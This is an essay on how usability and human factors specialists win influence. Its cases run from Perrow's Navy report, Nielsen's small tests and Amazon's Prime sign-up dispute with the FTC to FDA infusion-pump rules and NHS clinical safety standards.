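In *Organizational Context of Human Factors* (1982), a report for the US Navy, the sociologist Charles Perrow asked why design engineers so often ignored human factors specialists. One of his examples was a steam propulsion system that the Navy had put in about 100 ships without consulting human factors engineers. It ran at twice the pressure of the old system. Its operators worked on several decks, wore ear protection and communicated largely by loudspeaker. They needed a ladder and a flashlight to use some of the valves and gauges. Steam leaks were almost undetectable and could kill, so sailors carried a stick with a rag on it to find them. There were 37 serious boiler explosions in five years.

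Perrow thought that engineers responded to what top management rewarded, and that top management had little reason to care about designs that were hard to operate. He did not attribute the engineers' neglect of human factors to ignorance or contempt alone. Sailors bore the consequences, while naval officers in design and procurement moved to another post every two or three years. Senior managers might not hear about a problem until they had awarded the next contract. If operators complained, others thought they were making excuses, and after an accident investigators often blamed "operator error".

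Human factors engineers had little power to correct this. They were few, controlled little money, and often argued from common sense with colleagues who trusted numbers. At Boeing, one of them objected that the knobs on a radio receiver for the new 767 airliner were too hard to turn. When the designers rejected his objection, he tested the knobs and found that only the stronger half of men and the strongest quarter of women could turn them. The designers rejected that too, but gave in after he measured the knobs on three earlier Boeing aircraft and formally presented the comparison. By then Boeing had ordered the equipment, so the stiff knobs had become a half-million-dollar problem, by an informal estimate.

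Boeing was still one of the better places to do this work, and Perrow's theory explains why. Airlines can choose another manufacturer, crashes are public, and the pilots' union had the money to investigate accidents that officials blamed on pilots. Elsewhere, Perrow wanted companies to make designers operate their own equipment for a while, collect anonymous reports from operators, and require a human factors engineer to sign off on relevant designs.

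Perrow called most of this conjecture and knew of no systematic evidence for it. He also excluded products sold directly to large numbers of customers, such as personal computers. People who buy a computer for themselves suffer if it is badly designed and can choose a different one next time, so the manufacturer has a reason to care about its design. If he was right, usability specialists should have found it easier to be heard in consumer software than in the Navy.

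### The laboratories and the argument from profit

Dumas (2007), in *A Great Leap Forward*, recalls that between 1988 and 1993 all the large technology companies started or expanded usability groups, and that usability laboratories "sprung up like weeds". There, specialists watch and often record people trying to complete tasks with a product. Dumas, then a consultant, partly credits Apple's Macintosh, which seemed to show that ease of use sells. After the Macintosh, he no longer had to convince clients that usability mattered, and they argued instead about how much to spend on it.

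Specialists began publishing studies that compared the costs and benefits of their work. Suppose 100,000 people a month reach an online shop's payment page, and a simpler page leads another 2% of them to complete an order that earns the shop $5. The shop earns an extra $10,000 a month, which a manager can compare with the cost of designing and testing the new page. Dumas writes that such studies presented usability professionals as "team players who added value to products", when colleagues might otherwise have seen them as a costly obstacle to the schedule.

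Some groups went further and sold their services inside their own company. In *Corporate Strategy and Usability Research* (Rosenbaum, Humburg and colleagues, 1997), Janice Rohn of Sun Microsystems describes a business plan she wrote so that any group at Sun could pay for a usability study. This let her staff reach more products, but a product team that did not want criticism could presumably choose not to order a study. Microsoft had instead placed its usability engineers with the product teams. Mary Czerwinski, who managed one of its groups, said the engineers now joined projects at the concept stage but found it harder to share findings with one another.

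### Nielsen's cheap methods

Jakob Nielsen, one of the best-known usability specialists, thought his colleagues were scaring customers away. His *Guerrilla HCI* (1994) cites a published estimate that adding human factors work to a software project cost $128,330, several times the entire usability budget of most smaller companies. A project manager who believed this figure might do no usability work.

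Nielsen went through the estimate item by item for a medium-sized project. Not using a special video laboratory saved $17,600. Testing with three users at a time instead of five saved $11,520, and taking notes instead of analysing videotapes saved $5,520. He added $3,000 for an expert to inspect the design. The new total was $65,330, about half the original, and he thought small projects could spend even less.

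He also wanted to make the methods less intimidating. Collections of design guidelines typically had around a thousand rules, and he replaced them with ten principles he could teach in a single lecture. In his simplified version of a "thinking aloud" test, a developer gives a few real users typical tasks, asks them to say what they are thinking, and writes down where they get stuck.

Nielsen and Thomas Landauer had a mathematical argument for using so few people. Suppose each tester has a probability p of running into any given problem. One tester misses it with probability 1 − p, and n testers all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The expected share of problems that at least one of them finds is therefore

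1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.31, a value Nielsen used as typical, one tester finds 31% of the problems, three find about 67%, and five find about 84% (1 − 0.69^5). Ten more testers would raise the total to over 99%, but they would mostly run into problems the team already knew about. Fixing those problems first and then testing the new version would usually be more useful.

The formula assumes that testers encounter problems independently and that every problem is equally easy to find, but neither is quite true. Five testers from the same office may have similar habits and miss the same things. Problems also vary a great deal in how easy they are to find, which makes the formula too optimistic. If half the problems have a 57% chance of troubling each tester and the other half have a 5% chance, the average is still 31%. Five testers will find nearly all the common problems but only 23% of the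 rare ones, for a total of about 61% rather than the 84% the formula predicts. A team also can't be sure what p is for a new product, because it doesn't know how many problems it has missed. If p is 0.1, five testers find only 41%.

This matters most for safety. If one user in a hundred makes a dangerous mistake, a test with five people has only about a 5% chance of revealing it. The formula also gives that mistake the same weight as a confusing icon.

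Nielsen accepted that his methods would miss some problems, but argued that developers were much more likely to use them than the better methods. In a survey he cited, only 6% of Danish software developers had ever used thinking aloud. He also had some evidence that simplified testing works. He spent about 90 hours redesigning a set of bank account statements, testing most versions on one person. In a later experiment with 152 people, those who read the new statement answered 76% of questions about it correctly, compared with 56% for the original. They were no faster and not significantly more satisfied, but Nielsen had not been trying to improve speed or satisfaction.

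In another experiment, Nielsen asked computer science students with no usability training which of the two statements they would recommend to management. Students who had only looked at the statements split evenly. Among those who had each tested the statements on four people, 68% chose the new one and 16% the original. Watching a few people struggle seems to have persuaded students more than inspecting the statements themselves. However, the students had no stake in the original design, and a product manager who had promised to ship it the following week might have been harder to convince.

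### What practitioners said worked

*A Toolkit for Strategic Usability* (Rosenbaum, Rohn and Humburg, 2000) reports a survey of 134 usability professionals, mostly conducted at two conferences in 1999. Respondents rated how effectively different methods had helped usability work affect company-wide decisions, such as which products to prioritise. They rated only methods they had used, from 1 (extremely effective) to 5 (not at all effective).

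Laboratory testing got the best average rating, 1.61. Rosenbaum and colleagues suggest that this may be because tests let other team members see users struggle, which fits Nielsen's experiment. Working on high-profile projects (1.71), sitting with the engineers (1.77) and having support from senior management or the company's founder (1.79) also rated well. Training other departments rated worse, at 2.45, although nearly half the respondents had tried it.

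The more formal kinds of authority got some of the worst ratings. Company mandates and usability objectives averaged 2.60, and design review boards came last at 2.93. This doesn't show that release gates are useless, because only 27 people rated review boards, and a board that can only comment on a design is much weaker than one that can stop it. A company can also ignore its own mandate more easily than a requirement enforced by a regulator, such as compulsory usability testing of medical devices.

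All these ratings are opinions, and specialists may overrate the methods they enjoy. Still, the respondents had attended conference sessions on strategic influence, so they were probably fairly ambitious, and they did not claim much success. Of the 105 who rated the success of strategic usability in their organisation, none chose "very successful" and 14 chose "quite successful". The obstacles they mentioned most were a lack of time, money or staff, and resistance from engineers and managers. Some said they could not prove that their recommendations had made any difference in the market, which makes it harder to justify usability work by its effect on profit.

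In their 1994 book *Cost-Justifying Usability*, Randolph Bias and Deborah Mayhew predicted that within ten years companies would generally accept usability work and specialists would commonly justify it with figures for return on investment. When the second edition came out in 2005, usability was still not a routine part of software development, and specialists were still trying to make it one several years later. Better figures might have helped, but a manager who believed the figures could also find that they favoured a design that was worse for users.

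### Amazon's sign-up page

According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction* (2023), Amazon's Prime subscription cost $139 a year or $14.99 a month and brought in $25 billion a year. Shoppers who were not members often saw an offer to join while paying for something else. One version had a large orange button labelled "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping", and the only way to refuse was a much less prominent link. Clicking the button started a free trial of Prime, even if the shopper then abandoned the purchase, and the trial became a paid subscription unless the shopper cancelled.

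Amazon's researchers knew that some people were joining by mistake. They studied complaints, watched people shop and surveyed customers who cancelled. *Order* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2025) quotes an internal document that said "customers sign up without knowing they did" and another that called unintended enrolment "an unspoken cancer". The public version of the complaint blacks out Amazon's estimates of how many customers this affected.

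Many of the researchers belonged to a design group that was outside the Prime organisation and had no authority over the Prime sign-up pages. Amazon judged the design group partly on how many customer "frustrations" it eliminated, and the Prime organisation on its number of subscribers. The FTC alleges that the two groups argued about the pages for years.

In 2018, Amazon staff tested a clearer Prime sign-up page on a small share of American customers. The button read "Start your 30-day FREE trial", the link to refuse read "No Thanks", and the price appeared outside the small print. Fewer people signed up. Executives then met to discuss how many sign-ups the company was willing to lose to prevent unintended ones, and the Prime organisation ended the project.

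The design group appealed to Russell Grandinetti, a senior vice-president. At a meeting in June 2019, Neil Lindsay, the executive in charge of Prime, raised the idea of making it as easy to decline Prime as to join, which he called "scary". The FTC says that Grandinetti vetoed any change that would reduce enrolment and told the Prime organisation to improve the page "while not hurting signups". His formal authority is less clear, because the FTC says he was in charge of both groups, but the court's order says he took direct authority over Prime only in November 2021.

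Prime staff tried again in 2020. They wrote that Amazon had built up a "clarity debt", and asked managers to consider customers' trust and brand value as well as sign-ups. This was still a business case, but a long-term one. Lindsay agreed to support them, and that September Amazon introduced a proper "No thanks" button, a more visible price and a clearer label on the button for joining. Subscriptions fell, and by November Prime was going to miss its financial goals. In December, Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, a vice-president of Prime, decided to reverse the changes permanently. A group of designers and researchers asked Ghani to "urgently revisit" the decision, without success.

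The designers won the argument and got their design in front of customers, but it lasted only months. Amazon could count the subscribers it lost almost immediately, while nobody could say what the extra trust was worth or when it would show up in the accounts.

In March 2021 the FTC formally demanded information about Prime. Amazon's lawyers then took more control over decisions about the sign-up and cancellation pages, and after a meeting in May the company decided to change both. The old cancellation process, which Amazon called "Iliad", took at least six clicks over four pages on a computer. Amazon did not launch a shorter American version until March 2023, and did so in response to regulators, according to the court's order. Like Microsoft's security specialists before the 2002 memo, Amazon's designers had solutions ready when outside pressure came.

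### Amazon's answer and the settlement

The complaint is the FTC's account, and the FTC chose which documents to quote. Amazon (2023) asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its pages stated the price and automatic renewal prominently and repeatedly, that customers gave informed consent, and that they had simple ways to cancel. It called the FTC's theory of "dark patterns" (manipulative designs) too vague to obey, and asked how many clicks would be too many. Several employees testified that only a small number of customers had joined by accident. The executives testified that they constantly tried to improve the customer experience, and none of them thought the pages were deceptive.

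Amazon had a point about vagueness, since any shop promotes what it wants to sell. The drop in sign-ups may also have included people who wanted Prime but were put off by a duller page. But Amazon's own staff had concluded that the page confused people, and by the FTC's account, managers objected mainly to losing subscribers.

The court refused to dismiss the case. On 17 September 2025, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act by taking customers' billing details before telling them Prime's terms. MLex's *FTC scores key summary judgment win against Amazon* (2025) reports that he also found violations by Ghani and Lindsay personally. He left other questions for trial, including whether Iliad was simple enough, according to Courthouse News. Eight days later the FTC announced a settlement. Amazon would pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in compensation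 to customers, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). JURIST's *FTC settles Amazon Prime deceptive practices suit for $2.5B* (2025) reports that Amazon would also have to simplify cancellation.

The $2.5 billion fine doesn't prove that honesty would have been more profitable, because it equals only about five weeks of Prime fees at the rate in the complaint. The amount of revenue the clearer pages would have cost is hidden in the public documents, so the managers may have been right about the money. The rulings against two executives may be more useful to future designers than the fine, because they give managers a personal reason to listen.

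### Jobs that depend on revenue

Specialists who justify their jobs by the revenue they bring in are also vulnerable when revenue falls. Dumas recalls that the web brought usability professionals more jobs and higher salaries in the 1990s, but only temporarily. He gives no figures, and the dotcom bust put many engineers out of work too. Unlike engineering, though, usability testing is work that a company can usually skip and still ship a product.

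The way companies pay for usability work can make this worse. Of the 117 people who told Rosenbaum and colleagues how their groups were funded, 28 said their groups depended at least partly on payments for individual projects. If enough product managers stopped ordering tests, such a group could lose much of its work without any executive deciding to close it.

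## Usability in medical devices: influence through the regulator

A company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug pump to American hospitals, whereas Amazon needed no one's permission to publish a confusing sign-up page. If mistakes in using a device could seriously hurt someone, FDA expects evidence that ordinary users can operate it safely. Human factors engineers produce that evidence, so the company often can't start selling until their work is good enough.

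### Infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers drugs, nutrients or other fluids into a patient's body at a rate programmed by a nurse or sometimes the patient. American hospitals and other healthcare settings had more than two million of them in 2006.

Some pumps made programming mistakes easy. FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010) describes screens that didn't make clear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. If a nurse types 154 for a 154-pound patient and the pump reads the number as kilograms, it calculates a dose for someone more than twice as heavy. In another case, a software fault called "key bounce" made a pump occasionally register one press of the zero key as two. A nurse who correctly entered a rate of 10 could get 100, and might be the only person able to notice the error.

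From 2005 through 2009, FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events associated with infusion pumps. These reports included more than 500 deaths, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010). Manufacturers carried out 87 recalls, and FDA put 14 of them in its most serious class, for products reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death. The reports covered dead batteries, broken casings and failed alarms as well as confusing screens, and some of the patients might have died anyway, so the figures don't show how many deaths confusing screens caused.

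FDA concluded that many infusion pump problems came from poor design, which sometimes led users into error, whereas Perrow had complained that investigators tended to blame accidents on operators. The problems occurred across manufacturers and types of pump, and dealing with them case by case had not worked. In April 2010 FDA told all pump manufacturers that they might have to do more risk assessment before it would clear new or modified pumps, and warned that it might withhold clearance until it had inspected a manufacturer's factory. The head of its device centre called this the agency's first action against an entire class of devices, according to FDAnews' *FDA Targets Infusion Pumps in First Classwide Action* (2010).

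### From critical tasks to the final test

FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) sets out what the agency expects from manufacturers of all kinds of device. It is guidance, so a manufacturer may use another method that satisfies the law. The international standard IEC 62366-1 describes a similar process. According to *The role of the user within the medical device design and development* (Money, Barnett and colleagues, 2011), the European Union adopted an earlier edition of the standard in 2010, which legally required manufacturers to address usability before selling a device there.

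The manufacturer first identifies critical tasks, which could cause serious harm if users do them wrongly or skip them. Entering a patient's weight is a critical task if a pump uses it to calculate a dose. FDA wants manufacturers to judge tasks by how severe the harm could be, because they can't reliably predict how often people will make mistakes. A product team therefore can't dismiss a potentially lethal error as unlikely.

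For each task, the engineers then work out what users might do wrong. They study complaints about similar devices, inspect the design and watch people try early versions.

The next step is to redesign the device, and FDA ranks the possible remedies. In one of its examples, a dialysis machine has identical connectors for fresh and used fluid, and a user attaches them the wrong way round. The best remedy is to use different connectors, which makes the wrong connection impossible. Alarms and other protective features rank second. Warnings, instructions and training come last, because people forget their training and may not have the manual at hand.

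Finally, the manufacturer runs a validation test on the finished design. Participants perform every critical task in realistic conditions, which may include dim lighting or competing alarms. FDA recommends at least 15 people from each group of users, which means at least 30 for a pump used by both nurses and patients. The manufacturer's employees don't normally count. Participants get only the training that real users would get, followed by a gap in which they can forget some of it. Unlike participants in Nielsen's simplified tests, they aren't allowed to think aloud, because people don't normally work that way.

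The testers then interview the participants about every error and near miss. In a hypothetical example from FDA, three people start flushing a pump's tubing while it is still attached to the patient. The testers learn from the interviews that the screen confused all three, as well as two people who had done the task correctly. The manufacturer changes the screen and tests it again.

FDA sets no pass mark for usability tests, but it wants an explanation for every failure that could cause serious harm. The manufacturer can leave such a risk in place only if reducing it further is impractical and the device's benefits outweigh it. In *Basing Acceptance Criteria on Inferential Statistics versus Qualitative Analyses*, Israelski, a human factors director at the drug company AbbVie, writes that manufacturers "tried to game the system" by reporting that they had beaten numerical targets without explaining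 the failures. His example of a target is that 90% of new users should program a pump within five minutes.

### What 15 users can show

The formula behind Nielsen's small tests, 1 − (1 − p)^n, also shows how much a validation test can miss. The table applies it to three test sizes, where p is the share of users who make a particular error and n is the number of participants.

| Share of users who make the error | Chance of seeing it with 15 users | With 25 users | With 100 users |
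|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 93% | over 99% |
| 5% | 54% | 72% | 99% |
| 1% | 14% | 22% | 63% |

A test with 15 nurses has an almost 50% chance of missing an error that 5% of nurses make. If a hospital with 400 nurses bought the pump, about 20 of them would be prone to that error. An error that 18% of nurses make would still escape about one such test in twenty. A pass is therefore good evidence that the pump does not confuse a large share of its users, but weak evidence that it is free of rarer errors, which could still kill someone.

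The interviews improve these odds. Suppose 5% of nurses make the error, but 15% find the screen confusing and would say so when asked. In a test with 15 nurses, interviews then raise the chance of discovering the problem from 54% to 91%.

FDA supports its minimum with a study of 60 people using a piece of software. Random groups of 15 drawn from the 60 found 97% of the known problems on average, and never less than 90%. But a problem was "known" only if at least one of the 60 had run into it, and if 1% of users make an error, it is more likely than not that none of the 60 would make it. FDA acknowledges that nobody can calculate the right number of participants in advance.

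Borsci, Macredie and colleagues (2014) argue in *How many testers are needed to assure the usability of medical devices?* that even 50 participants may be far too few for some devices. They want manufacturers to estimate during testing how many problems remain undiscovered, and to keep testing until they have found enough. The extra testing could be expensive. *The Optimal Sample Size for Usability Testing, From the Manufacturer's Perspective* weighed the cost of extra participants against the manufacturer's expected losses from missed errors. For one adrenaline injector, results from the first 20 people suggested that the best sample size was 100. Some tests are still smaller than the FDA's minimum. *A Summative Usability Evaluation of an Infusion Pump Through Simulation-Based Testing* describes a final test in China with 12 nurses, and cites research showing that five to eight participants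 find 80% to 90% of problems.

### Leverage over the schedule

A manufacturer's human factors engineers get their leverage from FDA's power to keep a device off the market until it is satisfied with their evidence, though nothing in FDA's guidance gives them a veto. When FDA needs more information, it sends a letter that pauses its review and starts a new cycle (MPO, 2011). Bailey, a human factors manager at BlackHägen Design, writes that the manufacturer typically has 180 days to correct the problem. It may have to repeat the validation test, which is especially hard if the users are patients with a rare disease, and it loses sales while it waits. An engineer who warns that FDA will reject a test is therefore also warning that the launch will be late, which product managers care about even if they think the design is fine.

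If a manufacturer finds a harmful design flaw that it could correct, FDA also does not accept a promise to correct it in a later version. It accepts extra training or new instructions only with data showing that they work. Microsoft's security response staff often postponed fixes until the next version of a product, and Amazon's managers could weigh customers' confusion against lost subscriptions. A pump manufacturer has much less freedom to do either before launch. After launch, the pressure can take longer to work. Medical Device Network describes a 2010 recall of pumps whose manufacturer had long failed to correct many serious problems.

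Bailey reports FDA figures from 2020 showing that only 23 of 542 human factors submissions (4%) were ready for review when FDA first received them. Problems with the analysis of use-related risks contributed to 80% of the deficiencies. Bailey's firm does human factors work for manufacturers, so she has an interest in making it sound difficult. The figures suggest that FDA reads the submissions critically, but they don't show how many products it refused, how long the delays lasted, or how many of the deficiencies were dangerous designs rather than missing documents.

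The most direct evidence of influence inside companies comes from makers of products that combine a drug with a device, such as an injector pen. When FDA declines to approve a drug, it explains why in a complete response letter (CRL), and in 2025 it published almost 300 of these letters. *Read CRLs, review documents for human factors insights, experts say* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports how specialists use them. Tina Rees, director for human factors at Regeneron, said that after a letter about human factors, "All of a sudden, you get all the support you need." Some of Jiaying Shen's colleagues at Merck see human factors as a service group and not a strategic partner, so she shows colleagues the letters to "scare them a little bit". Like the privacy officers whom Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed, she can use other companies' troubles to win arguments at her own.

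These specialists were speaking at an industry conference and had reason to stress the importance of their work. But Rees's remark implies that the support was missing until FDA objected. Large drug companies now have human factors directors and teams, though this doesn't show how much the profession has grown because of FDA. Borsci and colleagues wrote in 2014 that many device manufacturers, especially small ones, still lacked the expertise to follow the standards.

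The leverage also depends on the harm being serious. If a pump is slow and annoying but safe, its designers have to argue for improvements on commercial grounds, as designers of ordinary software do.

### Testing at the end, or not at all

Some manufacturers treat validation as a test to pass at the end of development and don't test any earlier version. Bailey lists this among the causes of failed submissions. By the time of the final test, the design is finished and any change is expensive.

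Money and colleagues interviewed senior staff at 11 device manufacturers and found that many saw little benefit in formal human factors methods. These staff worried about delays and ethical approval, and thought a few senior doctors could tell them what they needed to know. One company consulted surgeons about a wound-care product that patients would use at home, and another consulted physicians about a monitor for nurses and clinicians. The sample was small, and practice may have improved since the study, which was published only about a year after the European requirement took effect.

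Many devices also reach the market without FDA seeing a validation test. In 2016 the agency proposed a list of high-priority device types whose makers should submit human factors data (Brennan 2016, *Human Factors Review*). In May 2026 it finished more general guidance, which took effect on 1 August. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing, illustrates the guidance with two changes to an implanted pump. If the manufacturer only enlarges the drug reservoir, without affecting any critical task, it can explain why no new test is necessary. If it replaces the doctor's old programming screen with a touchscreen, it should submit a full report and a new test.

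Even for a new device with critical tasks, the manufacturer may not need to submit test results. It considers how complex the device is, whether people have used similar designs safely, and how well existing safeguards work. A submission for a simple single-use finger-prick lancet, for example, can leave the results out. FDA declined to define a complex device, so manufacturers have some room to argue that theirs is not one. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical*, thinks the change may spare some companies from submitting results. But she expects reviewers to keep asking for them, and notes that FDA's standard application form now includes human factors in every review, which could lead to more testing overall.

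The new rules cover only what manufacturers send to FDA. Separate regulations still require many manufacturers to include usability among their design requirements, and FDA inspectors can ask to see the records. That August FDA also issued a new edition of its general guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), for which it had planned only minor changes. But engineers still have less leverage when FDA will probably never read their tests than when those tests could delay the launch.

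### Whether patients are safer

Recalls did not fall after regulators began asking for usability work. Borsci and colleagues report 407 device recalls in the United States in the third quarter of 2012, 70% more than a year earlier. In Germany, recalls rose from 721 in 2010 to 1,075 in 2013. But these totals cover every kind of fault, including many that no usability test would find. They can also rise because companies sell more devices or regulators look harder. Many recalled products may also have been designed before the requirements took effect.

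FDA's later web page, *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, doesn't settle the question either. It describes the agency as successful in carrying out its three planned actions: setting additional requirements, helping manufacturers improve their pumps and making users more aware of the risks. FDA could have done all three without reducing the number of injuries. Better evidence would come from comparing how often nurses make the same dangerous mistake on pumps designed before and after the new requirements.

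## Clinical safety in English health software: a required officer and weak enforcement

Like the FDA, England's National Health Service (NHS) expects safety evidence from manufacturers. Its standards cover the software that hospitals and general practices use, and require a clinician to approve the evidence. But no central body monitors whether manufacturers and hospitals follow the standards. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) reported that NHS organisations had no safety documents for about 70% of the software on which they gave full information.

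### A national programme without safety management

The standards grew out of the National Programme for IT, a huge project of the 2000s. It supplied systems for tasks such as booking hospital appointments, sending prescriptions and moving patients' records between general practices. In 2004, before the programme's major systems went live, the National Patient Safety Agency and the Department of Health commissioned a safety review from Mark Bolt, a risk specialist at the firm DNV.

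The review was not published, but Maureen Baker, who later led the programme's safety work, summarised it at a conference, as reported in Digital Health's *CfH says patient safety work has progressed* (2008). The programme had carried out no formal risk assessments, had no formal system for managing safety, and relied on clinicians "to instinctively address patient safety problems". An official from the safety agency said the review gave the programme "more Cs than Bs", according to Digital Health's *Patient safety becomes priority for NHS IT* (2006).

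Instinct was a poor safeguard because clinicians may rely on a warning that never appears. That same year, researchers tested four computer systems used by about three quarters of British general practices. All four could fail to give a warning when a doctor might have expected one (Digital Health's *GP systems need to improve safety features, says NPSA* (2004)).

The programme asked the safety agency for help, and Baker moved across to lead the work. Her team found no safety standard for health software, so it borrowed the principles of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-critical software. From 2005 each supplier had to assess what could go wrong with its product and write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The supplier then had to show that it had dealt with the risks. A group of clinicians and safety engineers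 reviewed the documents and issued a certificate if satisfied. Health Business' *Safety first for NHS IT systems*, an account from inside the programme, says no system went live without a certificate.

This was a release gate, and the people who ran it did not work for the suppliers. When asked what it meant for suppliers, the safety agency's official replied that their products might come out late. Baker's team also had power after release, when it tried to remove any danger within 24 hours, if necessary by switching a system off. That is far more than Andrew Harris could do about the login flaw at Microsoft.

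Baker and Harrison (2011) report in *Lessons from NHS Connecting for Health* that by March 2011 the programme had issued more than 250 certificates and received reports of 755 safety incidents, but they don't say how often the group refused a certificate. They wrote that there had been "no serious incidents to date" and took this as support for the method. But a later analysis that both of them helped write covered 850 events from 2005 to 2011 and linked 3% to patient harm, including three deaths. Some of those events may have happened after March 2011, but the certification process clearly didn't catch every problem.

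In 2009 the NHS turned the programme's approach into two standards, now called DCB0129 and DCB0160. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy it. The standards cover far more software than the national programme supplied. A national clinical safety group continued to review some safety cases, but each hospital became responsible for its own compliance.

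### Working through one hazard

Both standards require a clinical safety officer. NHS England, which runs the health service, says the officer must be a senior clinician registered with a professional body, such as the General Medical Council for doctors, and must have enough training in clinical risk management. Oskrochi and colleagues put the training at 9 to 12 hours, much of it online.

Suppose a company makes prescribing software for hospitals. A doctor prescribes amoxicillin, a kind of penicillin, to a patient who is allergic to penicillin, and the software shows no warning.

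The company's officer would normally find this hazard in a workshop with engineers, doctors, nurses and pharmacists, who go through each function and ask what could go wrong. The officer enters it in the hazard log, which lists every known hazard with its causes, its possible effect on patients and what the company has done about it. This hazard has several possible causes. A nurse may have typed the allergy as ordinary text, which the software can't match to a drug. Staff may not have asked about allergies, leaving a blank box that looks as if the patient has none. Or an update may have broken the link between amoxicillin and penicillin in the software's list of drugs.

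The officer then rates how bad the harm could be and how likely it is. A risk matrix in the NHS's *Core Information Standard* combines the two ratings into a score from 1 to 5. The two most severe categories also cover permanent, life-changing injuries, but for deaths the scores are:

| Likelihood of the harm | One patient could die ("major") | Several patients could die ("catastrophic") |
|---|---|---|
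| Very high | 5 | 5 |
| High | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 2 | 3 |

Scores of 4 and 5 are unacceptable. A score of 3 is acceptable only if reducing the risk further is impractical, and a score of 2 is tolerable if the cost of reducing the risk further outweighs the benefit.

The likelihood here is the chance that the patient comes to harm, which is lower than the chance that the warning fails. The patient dies only if the doctor doesn't know about the allergy, the pharmacist and the nurse both miss it, and the reaction is severe. The officer rates this "medium", which gives a score of 3, and looks for ways to reduce it.

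As with medical devices, the best remedy is to change the design. A real safety report, for the PRSB's *Clinical Referral Information Standard* (2019), deals with missing allergy information by requiring clinicians to record either "no known allergies" or "no information available". The company could do the same, have the software display a warning whenever it can't check a prescription, and test the drug list automatically before every update. With these changes, the officer rates the likelihood of harm "very low" and the remaining risk scores 2, though the harm would be just as severe if it happened.

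That score depends heavily on judgement. If the officer had chosen "low" instead of "very low", the score would still be 3, and the company would have to show that it could do nothing more. A broken drug list could also kill patients in several hospitals, and if the officer counts that as "catastrophic", the remaining risk can't fall below 3 however good the remedies are.

Teams seldom have much data to settle such questions. For *What is the Safety Case for Health IT?*, Habli, White and colleagues (2018) held three workshops with 34 clinicians, engineers and other specialists and reviewed the safety case reports for 20 systems. They found that teams mostly relied on expert judgement, often without explaining it. Some teams started with a risk rating in mind and then chose a severity and a likelihood to match it.

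Finally, the company summarises the argument and evidence in a clinical safety case report, which the officer reviews and approves. The company can use one report for every customer, but each hospital's own officer must also assess how the software will work there. For example, if a hospital copies in old records full of typed allergies, the manufacturer's redesign won't fix that problem.

### When managers disagree with the officer

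Suppose the product manager has promised the software to a hospital by April. The officer wants the message about unchecked prescriptions added before then, but the manager says training the doctors will be enough. The officer can refuse to approve the report. But NHS England's guidance for general practices, which describes the officer's duties in some detail, mentions no power to stop a release or protection from dismissal.

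Habli and colleagues found that nobody was sure who gave final approval. One participant said it was "not clear what process and who has ultimately signed-off". Senior managers were ultimately accountable, but they had little to do with the safety analysis and usually relied on the officers' advice. Organisations had come to see that advice as necessary for approval, which was an improvement on the early years of the national programme.

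Officers also tended to join projects late, and teams commonly analysed the risks near the end as a "tick-box exercise". Training was among the most common remedies, though participants considered it weak. NHS Digital's clinical safety team chose the participants and the reports, and two of the researchers belonged to that team. Those two researchers had more reason to praise the system than to criticise it, so the criticisms deserve some weight.

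The officer's professional registration provides another kind of leverage. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 1* (2025), written by a practitioner, says that approving safety documents creates "a very personal sense of jeopardy" and makes clinicians think hard about a risky product. A doctor who approves a dangerous product might have to answer for it to the General Medical Council. This gives the officer a strong reason to resist the product manager but gives the manager little reason to give in. The manager could also look for a more accommodating officer, since several consultancies hire them out.

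Oskrochi and colleagues write that good officers need confidence because they often have to challenge senior people during development or a purchase. Someone with two days' training may find that hard. Digital Health's *Digital clinical safety in the UK* (2025) reports that officers who answered a 2024 survey complained of too little capacity and too little support from senior leaders.

The officer's refusal would matter much more to the manager if hospitals would not buy the software without an approved report.

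### What the information requests found

Oskrochi and colleagues tested this indirectly by sending freedom of information requests in February and March 2025 to 239 hospital trusts, ambulance trusts and boards that plan local services. They asked how many digital health technologies each one used and how many of those had safety case reports under the two standards. By June, 204 had replied, and 178 of them gave figures that added up to 14,747 deployments. A product used at ten hospitals counts as ten deployments, because each hospital must do its own assessment.

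| Safety case reports the organisation held | Share of deployments | Deployments with data |
|---|---|---|
| Both the manufacturer's and its own | 17.3% | 9,292 |
| Only the manufacturer's | 8.7% | 8,560 |
| Only its own | 4.6% | 9,014 |
| Neither | 70.1% | 8,536 |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because not every organisation answered every question. For the same reason, the study's estimate that more than 10,000 deployments have no documented assessment is an extrapolation; organisations reported 5,982.

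The average organisation had both reports for 34.7% of its technologies, twice the overall share, so the organisations that listed the most technologies tended to do worse. Some of this difference may come from how organisations counted. Hospital trusts reported between 3 and 1,115 technologies, and one organisation thought the standards covered only its "five core" record systems. An organisation that counts only its most important software will probably look more compliant than one that counts everything.

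Thirteen organisations had both reports for everything they used, including one with 50 technologies, so full compliance is possible. Others had made little effort, including one that said it did not ask for the manufacturer's report when buying software, because suppliers "should provide this by default", and did not record whether they had provided it. Our product manager could have sold to that hospital in April without the officer's approval, and perhaps nobody would have noticed.

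### Missing documents and harm to patients

Pavard (2026), in *Cutting Through the Noise on DCB0129/0160 Compliance*, agrees that hospitals apply the standards inconsistently but objects to treating the study as evidence of danger, because a missing document doesn't show that a patient was harmed. Staff have used many old systems for years and know their weaknesses, so writing a safety case now might achieve little. Some manufacturers have probably written reports that hospitals never asked for or didn't keep. Pavard also points out that no published evidence shows that more safety officers would improve patients' health, and that clinicians who do this work have less time for patients. His firm sells clinical safety services, and so do two of the study's authors, so commercial interest is not a reason to trust one side over the other.

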